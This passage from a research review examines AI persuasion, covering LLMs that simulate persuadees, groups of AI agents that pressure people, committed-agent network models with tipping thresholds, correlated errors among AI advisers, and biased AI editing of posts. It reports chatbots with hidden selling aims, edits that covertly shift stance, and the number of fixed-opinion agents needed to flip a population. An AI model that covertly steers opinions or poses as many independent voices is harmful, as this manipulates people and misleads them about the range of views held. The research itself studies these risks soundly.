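Five of the six persuaders were leading AI models, and the sixth only repeated its conclusion. The sixth ranked first with one of the LLM persuadees, second with the other and last with the network. A developer who used either LLM persuadee to stand in for people when choosing or training a persuader could end up with a chatbot that only repeats its conclusion.

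### Predicting from the message alone

A much simpler approach ignores the person and predicts success from features of the message:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{persuaded})}{1 - P(\text{persuaded})} = \alpha + \sum_k \beta_k z_k$$

Each $z_k$ is a feature, such as length, and $\beta_k$ is its estimated weight. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) fitted such a model to ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and publicly mark the replies that change their mind. The paper used 3,016 pairs of replies, where both replies in a pair answered the same post but only one was marked as successful. Longer replies were more likely to succeed (an odds ratio of 1.46), as were replies with links (1.16), with words that the original post hadn't used (1.15) and with more definitive language (1.07).

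An odds ratio of 1.46 raises a 50% chance of success to 59%, so even the strongest feature is a weak predictor of whether a given reply will succeed. These figures also don't show that padding a reply would help, since people with better arguments may write more.

Features that sound relevant can also predict almost nothing. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), 1,035 people asked GPT-4o for everyday advice, and in some conditions the chatbot had a hidden aim, such as selling something. Scores from automated detectors of manipulative language were almost unrelated to how far people's beliefs moved. A general rating of how persuasive the chatbot was did slightly better, with a correlation of 0.14.

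The results of whole experiments are easier to describe than single replies. In a meta-analysis by Hölbling and colleagues, a statistical model explained 82% of the variation between studies in how AI compared with humans, but the model may be overfitted, so it may not reliably predict the results of new studies.

### LLMs that play the persuadee

Chen and colleagues also gave the ChangeMyView replies to eight LLMs, which played the original poster and decided whether each reply had changed their mind. Their answers differed from the real posters' in 41–46% of cases, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted about 75% of the replies that had failed, while GLM-4.7 rejected about 62% of those that had succeeded. Some of these mismatches may come from the data, since a poster who never read a reply counts as unpersuaded. But the LLMs agreed with each other considerably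 more than with people, which suggests that they share a way of judging arguments that differs somewhat from people's.

Simulations seem much more accurate when researchers average over many simulated people and compare experiments. In *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4 simulate the participants in 70 American survey experiments with 469 effects. The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts, even for studies that came out after GPT-4's training data ended. Correlations were lower in 15 megastudies, which are large experiments that each compare many treatments.

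However, the simulated effects were too large, by a factor of about two according to the economist Steve Bickley. If the real effect is 0.1 standard deviations and the simulation predicts 0.2, the error is 0.1, the same as if it had predicted no effect. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, found this pattern in the same archive. On the 156 comparisons for which the original researchers had a hypothesis, GPT-4's predictions had a correlation of 0.81 with the real effects, but their squared error was only 10% lower than that of always predicting zero. When Shao and colleagues shrank each prediction by a factor estimated from the other studies, the reduction rose to 66%.

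An uncalibrated simulation can rank treatments well, but its effect sizes need correcting against real experiments. No fixed correction will work for every model and outcome. In reconstructions of two experiments that told people how many others care about climate change, participants simulated by Claude Sonnet 5.5 moved too little on one outcome, their beliefs about what others think. Those beliefs changed by 0.065 standard deviations, compared with 0.351 for real people.

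### Realistic answers, wrong effects

Researchers often validate simulated people by checking whether their answers look like real ones. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested whether this is enough. They had three small LLMs simulate 59,508 people in 62 countries who had taken part in an experiment on climate messages. The simulated answers were off by 24–26 points on a 0–100 scale, hardly worse than the 23–24 points for simple regressions. But the LLMs' estimates of the messages' average effects were off by about 9 points, compared with about 4 for the regressions.

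The regressions' lead is unsurprising because they had real answers to learn from. But a check of realism would not have revealed this gap, which should worry users of simulations. Showing the LLMs answers from similar real people made the simulated answers more realistic but increased the error in the effects in eight of nine comparisons. Simulated people were also too consistent. The correlation between belief in climate change and climate action was 0.11 among real participants and 0.39 among those simulated by GPT-4o mini, so a simulation may overstate how much a change of opinion will change behaviour.

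Several studies cited in *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) found that simulated people also tend to vary too little. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) calls this the "average persona" problem. In one task, simulated players favoured the same numbers as people (33, 50 and 66) but chose other numbers much less often than people did. Low variation also distorts standardised effects. A 5-point shift is 0.2 standard deviations if answers have a standard deviation of 25, but 0.4 if the simulation halves that spread.

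LLMs that simulate people can invent differences between groups and understate real ones. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Synthetic Participants in Video-Based Studies* (2026) compared people's ratings of video messages with simulated ones. Two LLMs simulated higher ratings from younger viewers than from older ones, though real viewers showed no such difference, and they understated a real difference between women and men. *The AI interviewer* cites research by Cui and colleagues in which GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects in 154 psychology experiments but only 47% of the interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another. A campaign would need to predict these interactions to know which message works best for which group.

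### Forecasting one person

A forecast for one person can draw on what that person said. Shen and colleagues gave four LLMs the transcript of each advice conversation and the person's first rating, and had them predict the final rating. Predicted and actual changes correlated at 0.38 to 0.46, so the transcripts contained useful information.

GPT-4o, the best of the four models, still missed by 14.3 points on average. People's ratings moved up or down by almost 16 points on average, so predicting no change for everyone would have missed by that much. Llama 3.1 did slightly worse than this no-change prediction. Adding the person's demographics and personality scores made little difference for most of the models.

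*Digital twins*, LLMs given detailed information about a specific person, face the same difficulty. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) found only a modest correlation between the answers of twins and their human counterparts when comparing people on the same question. An earlier study had reported a much higher figure by comparing each person's answers across questions. A twin can score well on that measure just by agreeing with the statements most people agree with, which doesn't distinguish one person from another.

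Even a complete record of someone's ratings may not reveal the rule behind them. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed data from 240 people who had rated an AI's accuracy after each of ten trials in three tasks. On average, ratings moved about half as far as Bayes' rule prescribes. But 67% of the ratings didn't move at all, and those that did moved about as far as prescribed. A model in which everyone takes half-sized steps would match the average but mispredict nearly every individual step. People may also have changed their minds slightly without moving the slider.

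Biswas and colleagues fitted 18 models to these paths. To test whether the best-fitting model was likely to be the right one, they generated artificial paths from known models and checked how often the fitting procedure picked the model that had produced them. It did so 60% of the time for the model in which beliefs never change, but only 4–16% of the time for several others. Ten ratings were too few to tell most of the models apart, and a persuasive conversation with four messages provides even fewer.

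The three approaches are therefore useful for different predictions:

| Approach | Average effect | Ranking of messages | One person's path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message features | Reasonable in situations like those used for fitting | Weak for single messages | Not designed for it |
| LLM persuadees | Only after calibration on real experiments | Often good across survey experiments, poor for single replies | Not reliable |
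| Belief tracing | Not yet tested on new experiments | Resists empty repetition, but not yet checked against human rankings | Plausible steps, but no clear gain in accuracy so far |

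## Groups that mix people and AI agents

A chatbot told which stance to defend is a single conversation partner that won't change its position. A developer can just as easily put five such chatbots into one conversation under different names, or thousands into a social network. How much influence the extra agents have depends on whether people treat them as separate sources of opinion.

### One person facing several agents

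In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (2024), Song, Tan and colleagues at the National University of Singapore had 93 people discuss self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five AI agents. The agents agreed with the participant on one topic and disagreed on the other. A single agent presented all the arguments from a fixed script, while groups of three or five took turns presenting them, so the content was nearly the same regardless of the number of speakers. Participants knew they were talking to AI.

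On a six-point scale, people who faced three disagreeing agents moved 0.51 points towards them, while those who faced one moved 0.16 points away. Five disagreeing agents did not produce a detectably larger shift than one. People's own accounts gave a different picture:

| | One agent | Three agents | Five agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said that disagreeing agents had changed their opinion somewhat | 18% | 29% | 37% |
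| Said that they had felt pressure to agree | 3% | 12% | 20% |
| Increase in extremity when the agents agreed with them (points) | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.58 |

Song and colleagues conclude that five disagreeing agents are less persuasive than three. They attribute this to reactance, people's tendency to resist when they feel that someone is threatening their freedom to choose. Agents that agree with a person give that person nothing to resist, which would explain why five agreeing agents could still make opinions more extreme. One participant who faced five agents compared them to a high school clique.

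The evidence for this explanation is weak. Song and colleagues did not measure reactance, and they report no significant difference in opinion change between three and five disagreeing agents. Five disagreeing agents also did not create more pressure than three on the study's scale of normative influence (averages of 3.75 and 3.85, compared with 2.94 for one agent). With about 30 people per group, the apparent drop in opinion change from three agents to five may be due to chance.

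The finding that people felt more pressure from several agents than from one is better supported, and it suggests that some people do care about fitting in with machines. Part of the increase may have come from the host, another AI agent, which sometimes pointed out that the others all agreed. The number of agents had no detectable effect on ratings of informational influence. Song and colleagues suggest that people see AI agents as products of the same system and treat their agreement as repetition. That view was correct in this experiment, because five agents offered no more evidence than one.

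### Unanimous advisers and reluctant companions

Agreement among machines does seem to work as information when a question has a right answer. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, asked 348 people to predict whether someone earned over $50,000, would reoffend or would want a second date. Participants answered, saw advice from one, three or five AIs, and answered again. Each AI was a simple statistical model that was right 70% of the time, and people on their own were right 64% of the time. Final answers were slightly more accurate with three advisers than with one on income (73.7% compared with 70.6%) and dating, but not detectably so on reoffending. Five advisers were not detectably better than one on any task.

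Agreement among the advisers mattered more than their number. When people's first answer on reoffending differed from the majority answer of the five advisers, they switched 67% of the time if the panel was unanimous, 38% if one adviser dissented and 21% if the panel split three to two. Asch found a similar effect of unanimity in his experiments on judging lines. But someone who only counted votes would also switch more often when the majority was larger, and participants mentioned both counting and feeling that they had to go along.

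In the income task with three advisers, people who were right kept their answer only 21% of the time when the panel was unanimously wrong, compared with 60% when one adviser agreed with them. Giving the advisers faces, names and a conversational tone had no detectable effect on accuracy or on how often people changed their answers.

An agent can also influence someone by being persuaded itself. Sasaki and Inaba (2025), in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, had an AI urge 480 people to eat more healthily. In three of the four conditions, a second AI called Yuu took part as a fellow listener. Yuu was sceptical at first, then either gave in during the third of five turns or held out to the end. Compared with having no companion, the changes in attitude on a five-point scale were:

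| Companion | Difference from no companion |
|---|---|
| Chatted with the person first, then gave in | +0.27 (could be chance) |
| Gave in, without an earlier chat | −0.16 (could be chance) |
| Chatted with the person first, then held out | −0.36 |

The firmer result is that a companion who resists persuasion protects people from it, much as a dissenting adviser does. The paper's title suggests that a persuaded companion makes people easier to persuade, which is clear only in the comparison with a companion who held out. People's acceptance rose sharply when Yuu gave in, but some of that rise was a recovery, because their acceptance had been lower than in the group without a companion while Yuu was still sceptical.

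AI agents can affect a group without talking to anyone in it. In *When Proxy Agents Disagree, Do Humans Mirror?* (2026), Deng, Wang and colleagues trained small language models to reproduce the moral judgements of particular people. They then selected the dilemmas on which these "proxy agents" disagreed most, and found that the same dilemmas divided real people. Someone who chooses a group's discussion questions could use this method to make the group look more divided, or more united, without changing anyone's moral views.

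### Mixed networks

In a network, an opinion can reach people who never meet its source. *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this on five-by-five grids. Each position on a grid started with a statement for or against the claim that red meat causes cancer and cardiovascular disease. In each of eight rounds, a new participant at every position read the previous statements from that position and its neighbours. The participant chose the one the group would most likely agree with and rewrote it to reflect the group's views. The participants were all people, all copies of the LLM Grok-4-Fast, or half people and half copies, and nobody was told which statements came from AI.

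Another LLM coded each statement as $z = 1$ (for), 0 (neutral or mixed) or −1 (against). Polarisation is the variance of these codes:

$$P = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(z_i - \bar z)^2$$

With 14 statements for and 11 against, $P$ starts at 0.99. The grids ended as follows:

| Grid | Final polarisation | Correlation between neighbours | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 0.45 | 0.13 | 1 |
| AI only | 0.36 | 0.33 | 21 |
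| Mixed | 0.20 | 0.61 | 1 |

Gaubert and colleagues suggest that AI agents may bridge opposing views by writing statements that combine them. They call the results preliminary because they used one question and one model, and ran the human and mixed grids only once each. They did repeat the AI-only runs, and the 95% interval for the average of those runs is 0.22 to 0.49, which implies that single runs varied with a standard deviation of about 0.3. If grids with people vary as much, a gap of 0.25 between two single runs could easily arise by chance.

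Final polarisation also depended on the instructions. In AI-only grids, it was 0.57 when the researchers asked the agents for their own opinions and 0.36 when they asked for the group's. All the people were asked what the group would accept, and each took part only once, so the experiment tracks how statements change as they spread, not how anyone's opinion changes. Polarisation can also be low because one side has disappeared, as in the mixed grid, where no statements against the claim remained.

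### Agents that never change their opinion

Experiments with 25 positions cannot show what happens in a population of millions, so researchers use models. One family of models adds committed agents, or zealots, which influence others but never change their own opinion (a stubbornness of 1 in the Friedkin-Johnsen model).

The simplest version is the voter model, in which people copy an opinion outright instead of averaging. Suppose that 5% of a large population are AI agents committed to opinion A, and that everyone else starts with B:

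1. In each round, every person copies the current opinion of one randomly chosen member of the population.
2. In the first round, 5% of people happen to pick an agent and switch to A.
3. In the second round, people can pick an agent or a convert. The chance of picking someone with opinion A is now $0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.05$, or 9.75%, and this becomes the new share of people who hold A.
4. Converts can switch back by copying someone who holds B, but the agents never do, so the share keeps rising.

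If $z$ is the committed share and $x(t)$ the share of other people who hold A after round $t$, then on average

$$x(t+1) = z + (1-z)\,x(t)$$

The share who still hold B is therefore multiplied by $1-z$ each round. With $z = 0.05$, half the people hold A after 14 rounds and 90% after 45. A smaller committed share has the same effect but takes longer. *Breaking coexistence* (2025) states that any fixed share of committed agents on one side eventually converts an infinite population in this model. Committed opponents prevent this. If 5% are committed to A and 1% to B, the share of the rest who hold A settles at $5/(5+1)$, or 83%.

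A threshold appears once people need more than one example to change their mind. Suppose that each person consults two random members and switches only if both hold the other opinion. If $a$ is the share of the whole population that holds A, a person with opinion B switches with probability $a^2$, and one with opinion A switches back with probability $(1-a)^2$. Short of complete victory for A, the two flows balance when

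$$2a^2 - (1+z)\,a + z = 0$$

This equation has a solution only if $(1+z)^2 \geq 8z$, so the critical committed share is $z = 3 - 2\sqrt{2}$, or about 17%. With 10% committed agents, support for A stalls at 11.5%, made up of the committed agents and a few temporary converts. With 18%, support grows until everybody holds A.

The 17% figure depends on four assumptions: everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, people have no evidence or convictions of their own, nobody is committed to B, and people give an AI agent's opinion as much weight as a person's. In the online networks studied in *Voter model can accurately predict individual opinions in online populations* (2025), committed users had much less reach in the two networks where they made up the largest share of users, so their numbers alone would overstate their influence there.

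Influence also depends on existing convictions. *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026) describes a simulation in which 80 AI advocates argued against the majority view among 200 simulated people. The advocates were 29% of the population, well above the 17% threshold. They reversed many of the simulated people's views on capitalism, where the initial consensus was weak, but on feminism, where it was strong, they mainly moved supporters to neutrality. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* reports that in populations made up only of LLMs, a stubborn 10% of agents mostly prevented agreement instead of winning the others over.

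Sudden shifts in opinion are possible even without committed agents. *Human-AI ecosystem with abrupt changes as a function of the composition* (Contucci, Kertész and Osabutey, 2022) adapts a model of magnetism from physics to a population in which people and AI agents influence each other in pairs and in groups of three. For some strengths of these influences, a tiny increase in the share of AI agents flips the average opinion. For others, such as when influence is equally strong in all groups of three, the share makes no difference. No one has measured these strengths in a real population, so the model can't be used to estimate how likely a sudden flip is.

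### Copying what pays

Evolutionary models describe behaviour instead of opinions, and the people in them copy whatever has worked well for others. *Facilitating Cooperation in Human-Agent Hybrid Populations through Autonomous Agents* (Guo, Shen and colleagues, 2024) presents models in which people and artificial agents meet in pairs and each either cooperates or defects. Two cooperators get 1 point each and two defectors get 0. If one cooperates and the other defects, the cooperator gets $S$ and the defector gets $T$. People gradually adopt the behaviour that scores higher, while the agents keep a fixed strategy.

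In a stag hunt, cooperation pays only if the other player cooperates too. With $S = -0.2$ and $T = 0.6$, and a share $c$ of partners who cooperate, cooperating is more profitable when

$$c - 0.2\,(1-c) > 0.6\,c$$

which means when $c$ is above one third. If nobody cooperates at first, nobody has a reason to start. Agents that always cooperate solve this problem once they make up more than a third of the population, or one agent for every two people, because cooperation then pays from the beginning and people copy it until everyone cooperates.

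The same agents reduce cooperation among people in a snowdrift game. Two drivers are stuck behind a snowdrift, and each would prefer that the other shovelled, but shovelling alone is better than staying stuck. With $S = 0.5$ and $T = 1.2$, cooperating is more profitable only while fewer than 71% of partners cooperate, so a population without agents settles at 71% cooperation. Agents that always cooperate take over some of the shovelling. If they make up half of the population, only 43% of people cooperate, and if they make up more than 71%, no people do. Agents that never cooperate have the opposite effect, and two of them for every five people are enough to make all the people cooperate.

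Guo and colleagues present this as a surprising benefit of defecting agents, but at that point the share of the whole population that cooperates is still 71%, so the agents have only changed who cooperates. The result also depends on people closely copying whoever is most successful. When they copy almost at random and can copy the agents too, cooperative agents raise human cooperation in this game as well.

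Agents that adapt to each person can have stranger effects. *Fairness and Deception in Human Interactions with Artificial Agents* (Cimpeanu and Stewart, 2023) models the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, both get nothing. Without artificial agents, people in the model drift towards offering nothing and accepting anything. The agents are meant to encourage fairness. They favour generous offers, but they also estimate the least that each person would accept and offer that amount.

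When agents take part in about a tenth of all interactions, the population can end up in one of three states, depending on where it starts. People may become fair to everyone, or they may stay selfish. In the third state, they make fair offers that satisfy the agents but reject every offer from another person. This happens because the agents offer more to demanding people, so people's demands rise until no human offer can meet them. Cimpeanu and Stewart find that suitable rules for which offers the agents accept can prevent this third state.

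Some experiments with real people support the idea that a few simple agents can help a group. Han, Leibo and colleagues cite two in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026). In one, a few bots that behaved randomly improved people's coordination on a network. In the other, partners who always cooperated stabilised cooperation among more selfish players. The paper also notes that models like these usually treat artificial agents as independent of each other, although one company may own many of them.

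### When many copies count as one

For a person trying to work out what is true, the value of several agreeing agents depends on whether they make the same mistakes. If $n$ voters are equally accurate and their errors have an average correlation of $\rho$, their average vote is as steady as that of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent voters. This number can never exceed $1/\rho$. At a correlation of 0.1, for example, a committee of a thousand is worth about ten independent voters, as *Odds Law* (2026) calculates.

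Unanimity loses value even faster. Suppose that five advisers are each right two times in three. With probability $\rho$ they all repeat one shared answer, and otherwise they judge independently, which gives their errors a correlation of exactly $\rho$. Someone who starts at even odds and hears all five agree should then believe them to this degree:

| Correlation of errors | Effective voters | Belief after unanimous advice | Accuracy of the majority |
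|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 97% | 79% |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 83% | 78% |
| 0.4 | 1.9 | 72% | 74% |
| 1 | 1 | 67% | 67% |

Even a low correlation between advisers' answers matters because independent advisers would almost never all be wrong together. If they sometimes share an answer instead of answering independently, most of their unanimous mistakes happen when they do.

Copies of one model are often close to the bottom row. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), LLMs predicted how individual people would vote, five times per person. Claude gave the same answer all five times for over 99% of people, and Llama did so for 84–90%. Combining repeated answers removes only the errors that vary between runs, so it adds almost nothing for Claude and a little for Llama. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) reports that telling each copy to reason differently did not solve this problem on competition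 mathematics.

Different models are more independent than copies of one model, but they still make many of the same errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 among nine LLMs, which made them equivalent to 2.2 independent voters. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found stronger correlations among more accurate models and among those from the same developer, so using more accurate models may not make a panel more diverse.

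The most extreme case comes from the stock market. In *Unanimously Bullish*, Zhang (2026) collected daily recommendations from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large American stocks. In calm markets, when all three made a recommendation on the same stock, all three recommended buying about 97% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.96, and their majority was right 59.9% of the time, compared with 64.9% for a majority of independent voters with the same individual accuracy. This correlation probably overstates how alike the models are in general, because the data cover nine months in one market and consist mostly of technology stocks, which tend to rise and fall together.

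People who see several AIs agree cannot easily tell whether the AIs' errors are independent. The advisers in Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment had all learned from the same 500 cases. In the income task, when all three advisers contradicted a participant, the participant switched to their answer 84% of the time. The reported rates imply that the advisers were right in only about half of these cases. They would have been right in nearly 90% if their errors had been independent of each other and of the participant's.

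Copies of one model can still provide more evidence than a single agent if they bring different facts, because a checkable fact has the same value whoever mentions it. Social pressure, like influence in the committed-agent models, depends on how many separate speakers people think they are hearing. If everyone recognised a thousand accounts as one model and counted them as one speaker, those accounts would lose nearly all their ability to tip a population.

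Sharing a model can make people's errors correlated too. Suppose that a large group votes on a factual question, and that its members and a chatbot are each right two times in three. If the members judge independently, the majority is almost certainly right. If each member instead adopts the chatbot's answer half the time, only a third of the group votes correctly when the chatbot is wrong, so the majority is right only as often as the chatbot. With these accuracies, the same happens in any large enough group whose members follow the chatbot more than a quarter of the time.

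## When AI edits or explains what people say to each other

People who consult the same chatbot can pick up its errors without talking to each other. When they do talk, an AI system may polish a post before anyone else sees it, summarise a long discussion or explain what somebody meant. This AI-mediated communication may shift opinions even when nobody has told the system to argue for anything, if its changes lean in one direction across millions of messages.

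### Edits that lean one way

Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, gave nine LLMs short texts that people had written on 13 contested topics. The models had to improve the texts or turn them into social media posts, under instructions to preserve the writer's voice and meaning. To check whether they did, the researchers built five classifiers for each topic. These compare a text with known examples from both sides and score it from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). If $x_i$ is the score of the original and $y_i$ that of the edited version, the bias of the edit is

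$$\beta_i = y_i - x_i$$

When Gemma 3 edited a set of Twitter posts, it shifted the average stance towards "in favour" on every topic except atheism, where it shifted it towards "against". Other models behaved similarly, with a few exceptions. Clearer wording alone would not explain these shifts, because it would move supporters' posts up and opponents' posts down, and with equal numbers of both, the changes would roughly cancel. The main analysis left out edits that switched sides, because a user would probably reject them, so this bias consists of changes that a user could easily miss.

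The classifiers are a possible weakness because they learned from human writing. Edited posts differ from tweets in style as well as content, and a classifier may mistake a difference in style for a difference in content. As a check, the researchers added political viewpoints to the prompt. As the viewpoints became more conservative, the bias in favour of abortion weakened and then reversed. The scores therefore respond to opinion, but they could still contain a constant error.

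Asking a model for its opinion is a poor way to find out how it will edit posts. The researchers had each model write a statement of its own on each topic and scored that too. The correlation between stated opinion and editing bias was 0.41, so one accounts for only about 17% of the variation in the other. The models wrote favourably about atheism but edited posts against it. Perhaps they understand "improving" a post partly as making it less offensive. Softening an attack on feminism would move a post in favour of feminism, and softening an attack on religion would move a post against atheism.

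### The unseen neighbour

Tsirtsis and colleagues add the editor to the Friedkin-Johnsen model. People keep a weight $\theta_i$ on their starting opinion as before, but they average the edited versions of other people's opinions:

$$x_i(t+1) = \theta_i\, x_i(0) + (1-\theta_i)\sum_j w_{ij}\, f\big(x_j(t)\big)$$

The function $f$ turns the opinion that a person holds into the one that others read. In the simplest case it is a straight line:

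$$f(x) = m x + (1-m)\,\nu$$

Here $m$, between 0 and 1, is the weight that the original opinion keeps, and $\nu$ is the AI's neutral point, the only opinion it leaves unchanged. With $m = 0.8$ and $\nu = 0.7$, a post at 0.2 reads like one at 0.3, and a post at 0.9 reads like one at 0.86. Since each person's weights add up to 1, inserting $f$ gives

$$x_i(t+1) = \theta_i\, x_i(0) + (1-\theta_i)\,m\sum_j w_{ij}\, x_j(t) + (1-\theta_i)(1-m)\,\nu$$

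The last term is the same one that a committed agent with the fixed opinion $\nu$ would add if every user listened to it. Unlike such an agent, the AI has no account, so users can't argue with it or stop following it. Probine and colleagues fitted an equation of the same form to groups of LLMs, with the models' built-in opinion $b$ in place of $\nu$. An opinion built into a model can therefore influence people who never talk to the model.

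The effect on the average opinion $\bar x$ is easy to derive if everyone is equally stubborn and has the same total influence on others. The average then follows

$$\bar x(t+1) = \theta\,\bar x(0) + (1-\theta)\big[m\,\bar x(t) + (1-m)\,\nu\big]$$

Without editing ($m = 1$), it would stay at $\bar x(0)$. With editing, it settles where $\bar x(t+1) = \bar x(t)$, and solving for the total shift gives

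$$\bar x(\infty) - \bar x(0) = \frac{1-\theta}{\theta + (1-\theta)(1-m)} \times (1-m)\big(\nu - \bar x(0)\big)$$

The part after the multiplication sign is the one-off bias, which is how far the average would move if the AI edited everyone's starting opinion once. The fraction is the amplification factor.

Suppose that stubbornness is 0.3, $m$ is 0.8, $\nu$ is 0.7 and the average opinion starts at 0.45, slightly against the topic. The one-off bias is $0.2 \times 0.25 = 0.05$. The amplification factor is $0.7/(0.3 + 0.14)$, or about 1.6, so the average rises by about 0.08 to 0.53, slightly in favour. The bias grows because edited posts shift readers' opinions, readers write their next posts from those shifted opinions, and the AI then edits those posts too.

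| Stubbornness $\theta$ | Weight kept $m$ | One-off bias | Amplification factor | Final shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 3.2 | 0.16 |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 1.6 | 0.08 |
| 0.65 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.0125 | 2.1 | 0.03 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 |

All rows use the same $\nu$ and starting average. The factor exceeds 1 only if $m(1-\theta) > \theta$, which is impossible once stubbornness reaches 0.5. Light edits have a larger factor than heavy ones, although heavy edits move the average further in total.

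It is uncertain whether people are open enough to others' opinions for the network to amplify the bias. In the experiments with dots, participants gave a partner's estimate a weight of roughly 0.3 to 0.4. If that corresponds to a stubbornness of about 0.65, the network would halve the bias instead. But those participants had seen the dots themselves and heard from one partner at a time. People may be less stubborn about issues they know mainly from what others write.

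### Simulations on real networks

In real networks some people have far more influence than others, and real edits don't follow a straight line. Tsirtsis and colleagues therefore simulated the process on a Twitter network of about 80,000 users with 1.7 million follower connections. They estimated $f$ for each topic from Gemma's actual edits and gave the editor to a random share of users. The more users had it, the further the average opinion on abortion moved from opposition towards support. Opinion also tended to shift more on topics where the editing bias was larger.

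With 60% of users editing their posts, the average moved by up to 8.9 times the one-off bias across many combinations of stubbornness and starting opinions, but this maximum is not typical. In the linear model, the ratio is always below $(1-\theta)/\theta$, so reaching 8.9 would require a stubbornness of about 0.1 or less. The shift was largest when the population was almost evenly divided and the AI favoured the smaller side. The simulations used a real network and real edits, but the users' opinions and reactions were assumed.

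### What one guideline can do

AI can also change how people read a post without altering the post itself. On X, users can click "Explain this post" to get context from the chatbot Grok. Tsirtsis and colleagues reproduced this feature using the prompt that X has published. They ran it five times on each of 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts, then used another LLM to classify the 1,170 claims that Grok made.

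For pro-choice posts, 35% of the claims supported the post's position and 10% opposed it. For pro-life posts, most supported it and 4% opposed it. The estimated gap in support was 24 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 9 to 38.

The researchers then removed each of the prompt's four guidelines in turn. Removing the one that asked for "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives" cut the 24-point gap by about 20 points, leaving no detectable gap. A platform can rewrite that instruction at any time. Gemma's edits leaned the other way on the same issue, so the direction of the bias depends on the model and its instructions. The audit covered only one issue and used posts from 2016.

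### Do edited messages change their readers?

Neither the simulations nor the audit measured how real readers respond. The model assumes that writers accept the AI's version and that readers take it at face value and shift their views towards it.

Experimental evidence supports the first assumption. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 people in the UK wrote paragraphs about political proposals. An LLM then wrote its own version from the writer's rating, bullet points or full paragraph, and the writers could edit it until it reflected their opinion. They edited it only 23% of the time, and they preferred the AI version to their own in 63% of cases. Warning writers about possible distortions did not reliably change either figure.

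Writers seemed more extreme by 4.5 points out of 100 and more confident by 7.8 points when they used AI, even to readers who knew nothing about it. They also seemed friendlier and less angry, which fits the idea that models soften attacks. Prompting the models to preserve the writer's stance did not significantly reduce the added extremity. Using a reward model to choose among several drafts cut it by about half, but writers then preferred the AI version less often (49% of the time instead of 59%).

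Making posts more extreme is a different distortion from the one in the linear model, which pulls everyone towards the same point. An editor that makes both sides firmer would have an $m$ above 1 and a neutral point in the middle. With $m = 1.1$ and a stubbornness of 0.3, a camp whose members listen only to each other would end up 30% further from the middle than it started. A real editor may well push all posts in one direction and also make each one sound more certain.

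The last assumption is the weakest. In a separate experiment, 7,996 readers rated their agreement with proposals before and after reading a paragraph about them. AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers 1.41 points further towards the paragraph's position than human-written ones. The difference was 2.87 points where the AI had changed readers' perceptions the most, and there was no detectable difference where it had changed them the least.

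Röttger and colleagues take this as a sign that distortion causes the extra persuasion. But the AI changed perceptions most when the writer's own paragraph was weak, and a better-written version should be more persuasive even if it expresses the same opinion. The experiment also doesn't test the network model directly. If AI makes both sides more persuasive, the gains largely cancel out in the average. For the average to move as predicted, editing would have to bring readers closer to the AI's neutral point whichever side the writer is on, and neither project measured that.

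Telling readers that AI was involved may lower their trust in the writer without making the message less persuasive. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025), 261 participants generally rated writers as less trustworthy, caring and competent after learning that AI had been involved, especially in personal messages. However, AI labels on policy messages had no detectable effect on how persuasive the messages were.

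### Writers who change their own minds

In the model, an edit changes what others read but not the writer's opinion. Experiments on writing assistants suggest that writers are also affected. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people whether social media is good for society. Some wrote their answer with an assistant that the researchers had set to suggest text arguing for one side. They were about twice as likely to argue that side as people who wrote alone.

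Their opinions shifted too. In a later survey, 45% of those with the positive assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those without one. Haste explains only part of the effect on what people wrote, because the effect persisted among those who spent four to six minutes on a post of about five sentences.

Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues extended this work in two experiments with 2,582 people, as Dolan reports in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (2026). One-sided suggestions moved opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, or about 12 points out of 100. An open argument with a chatbot about universal basic income had about the same effect. Even the roughly 30% of participants who accepted none of the suggestions changed their views. People who instead read the same arguments as a list before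 writing changed theirs less, so the information alone can't explain the shift.

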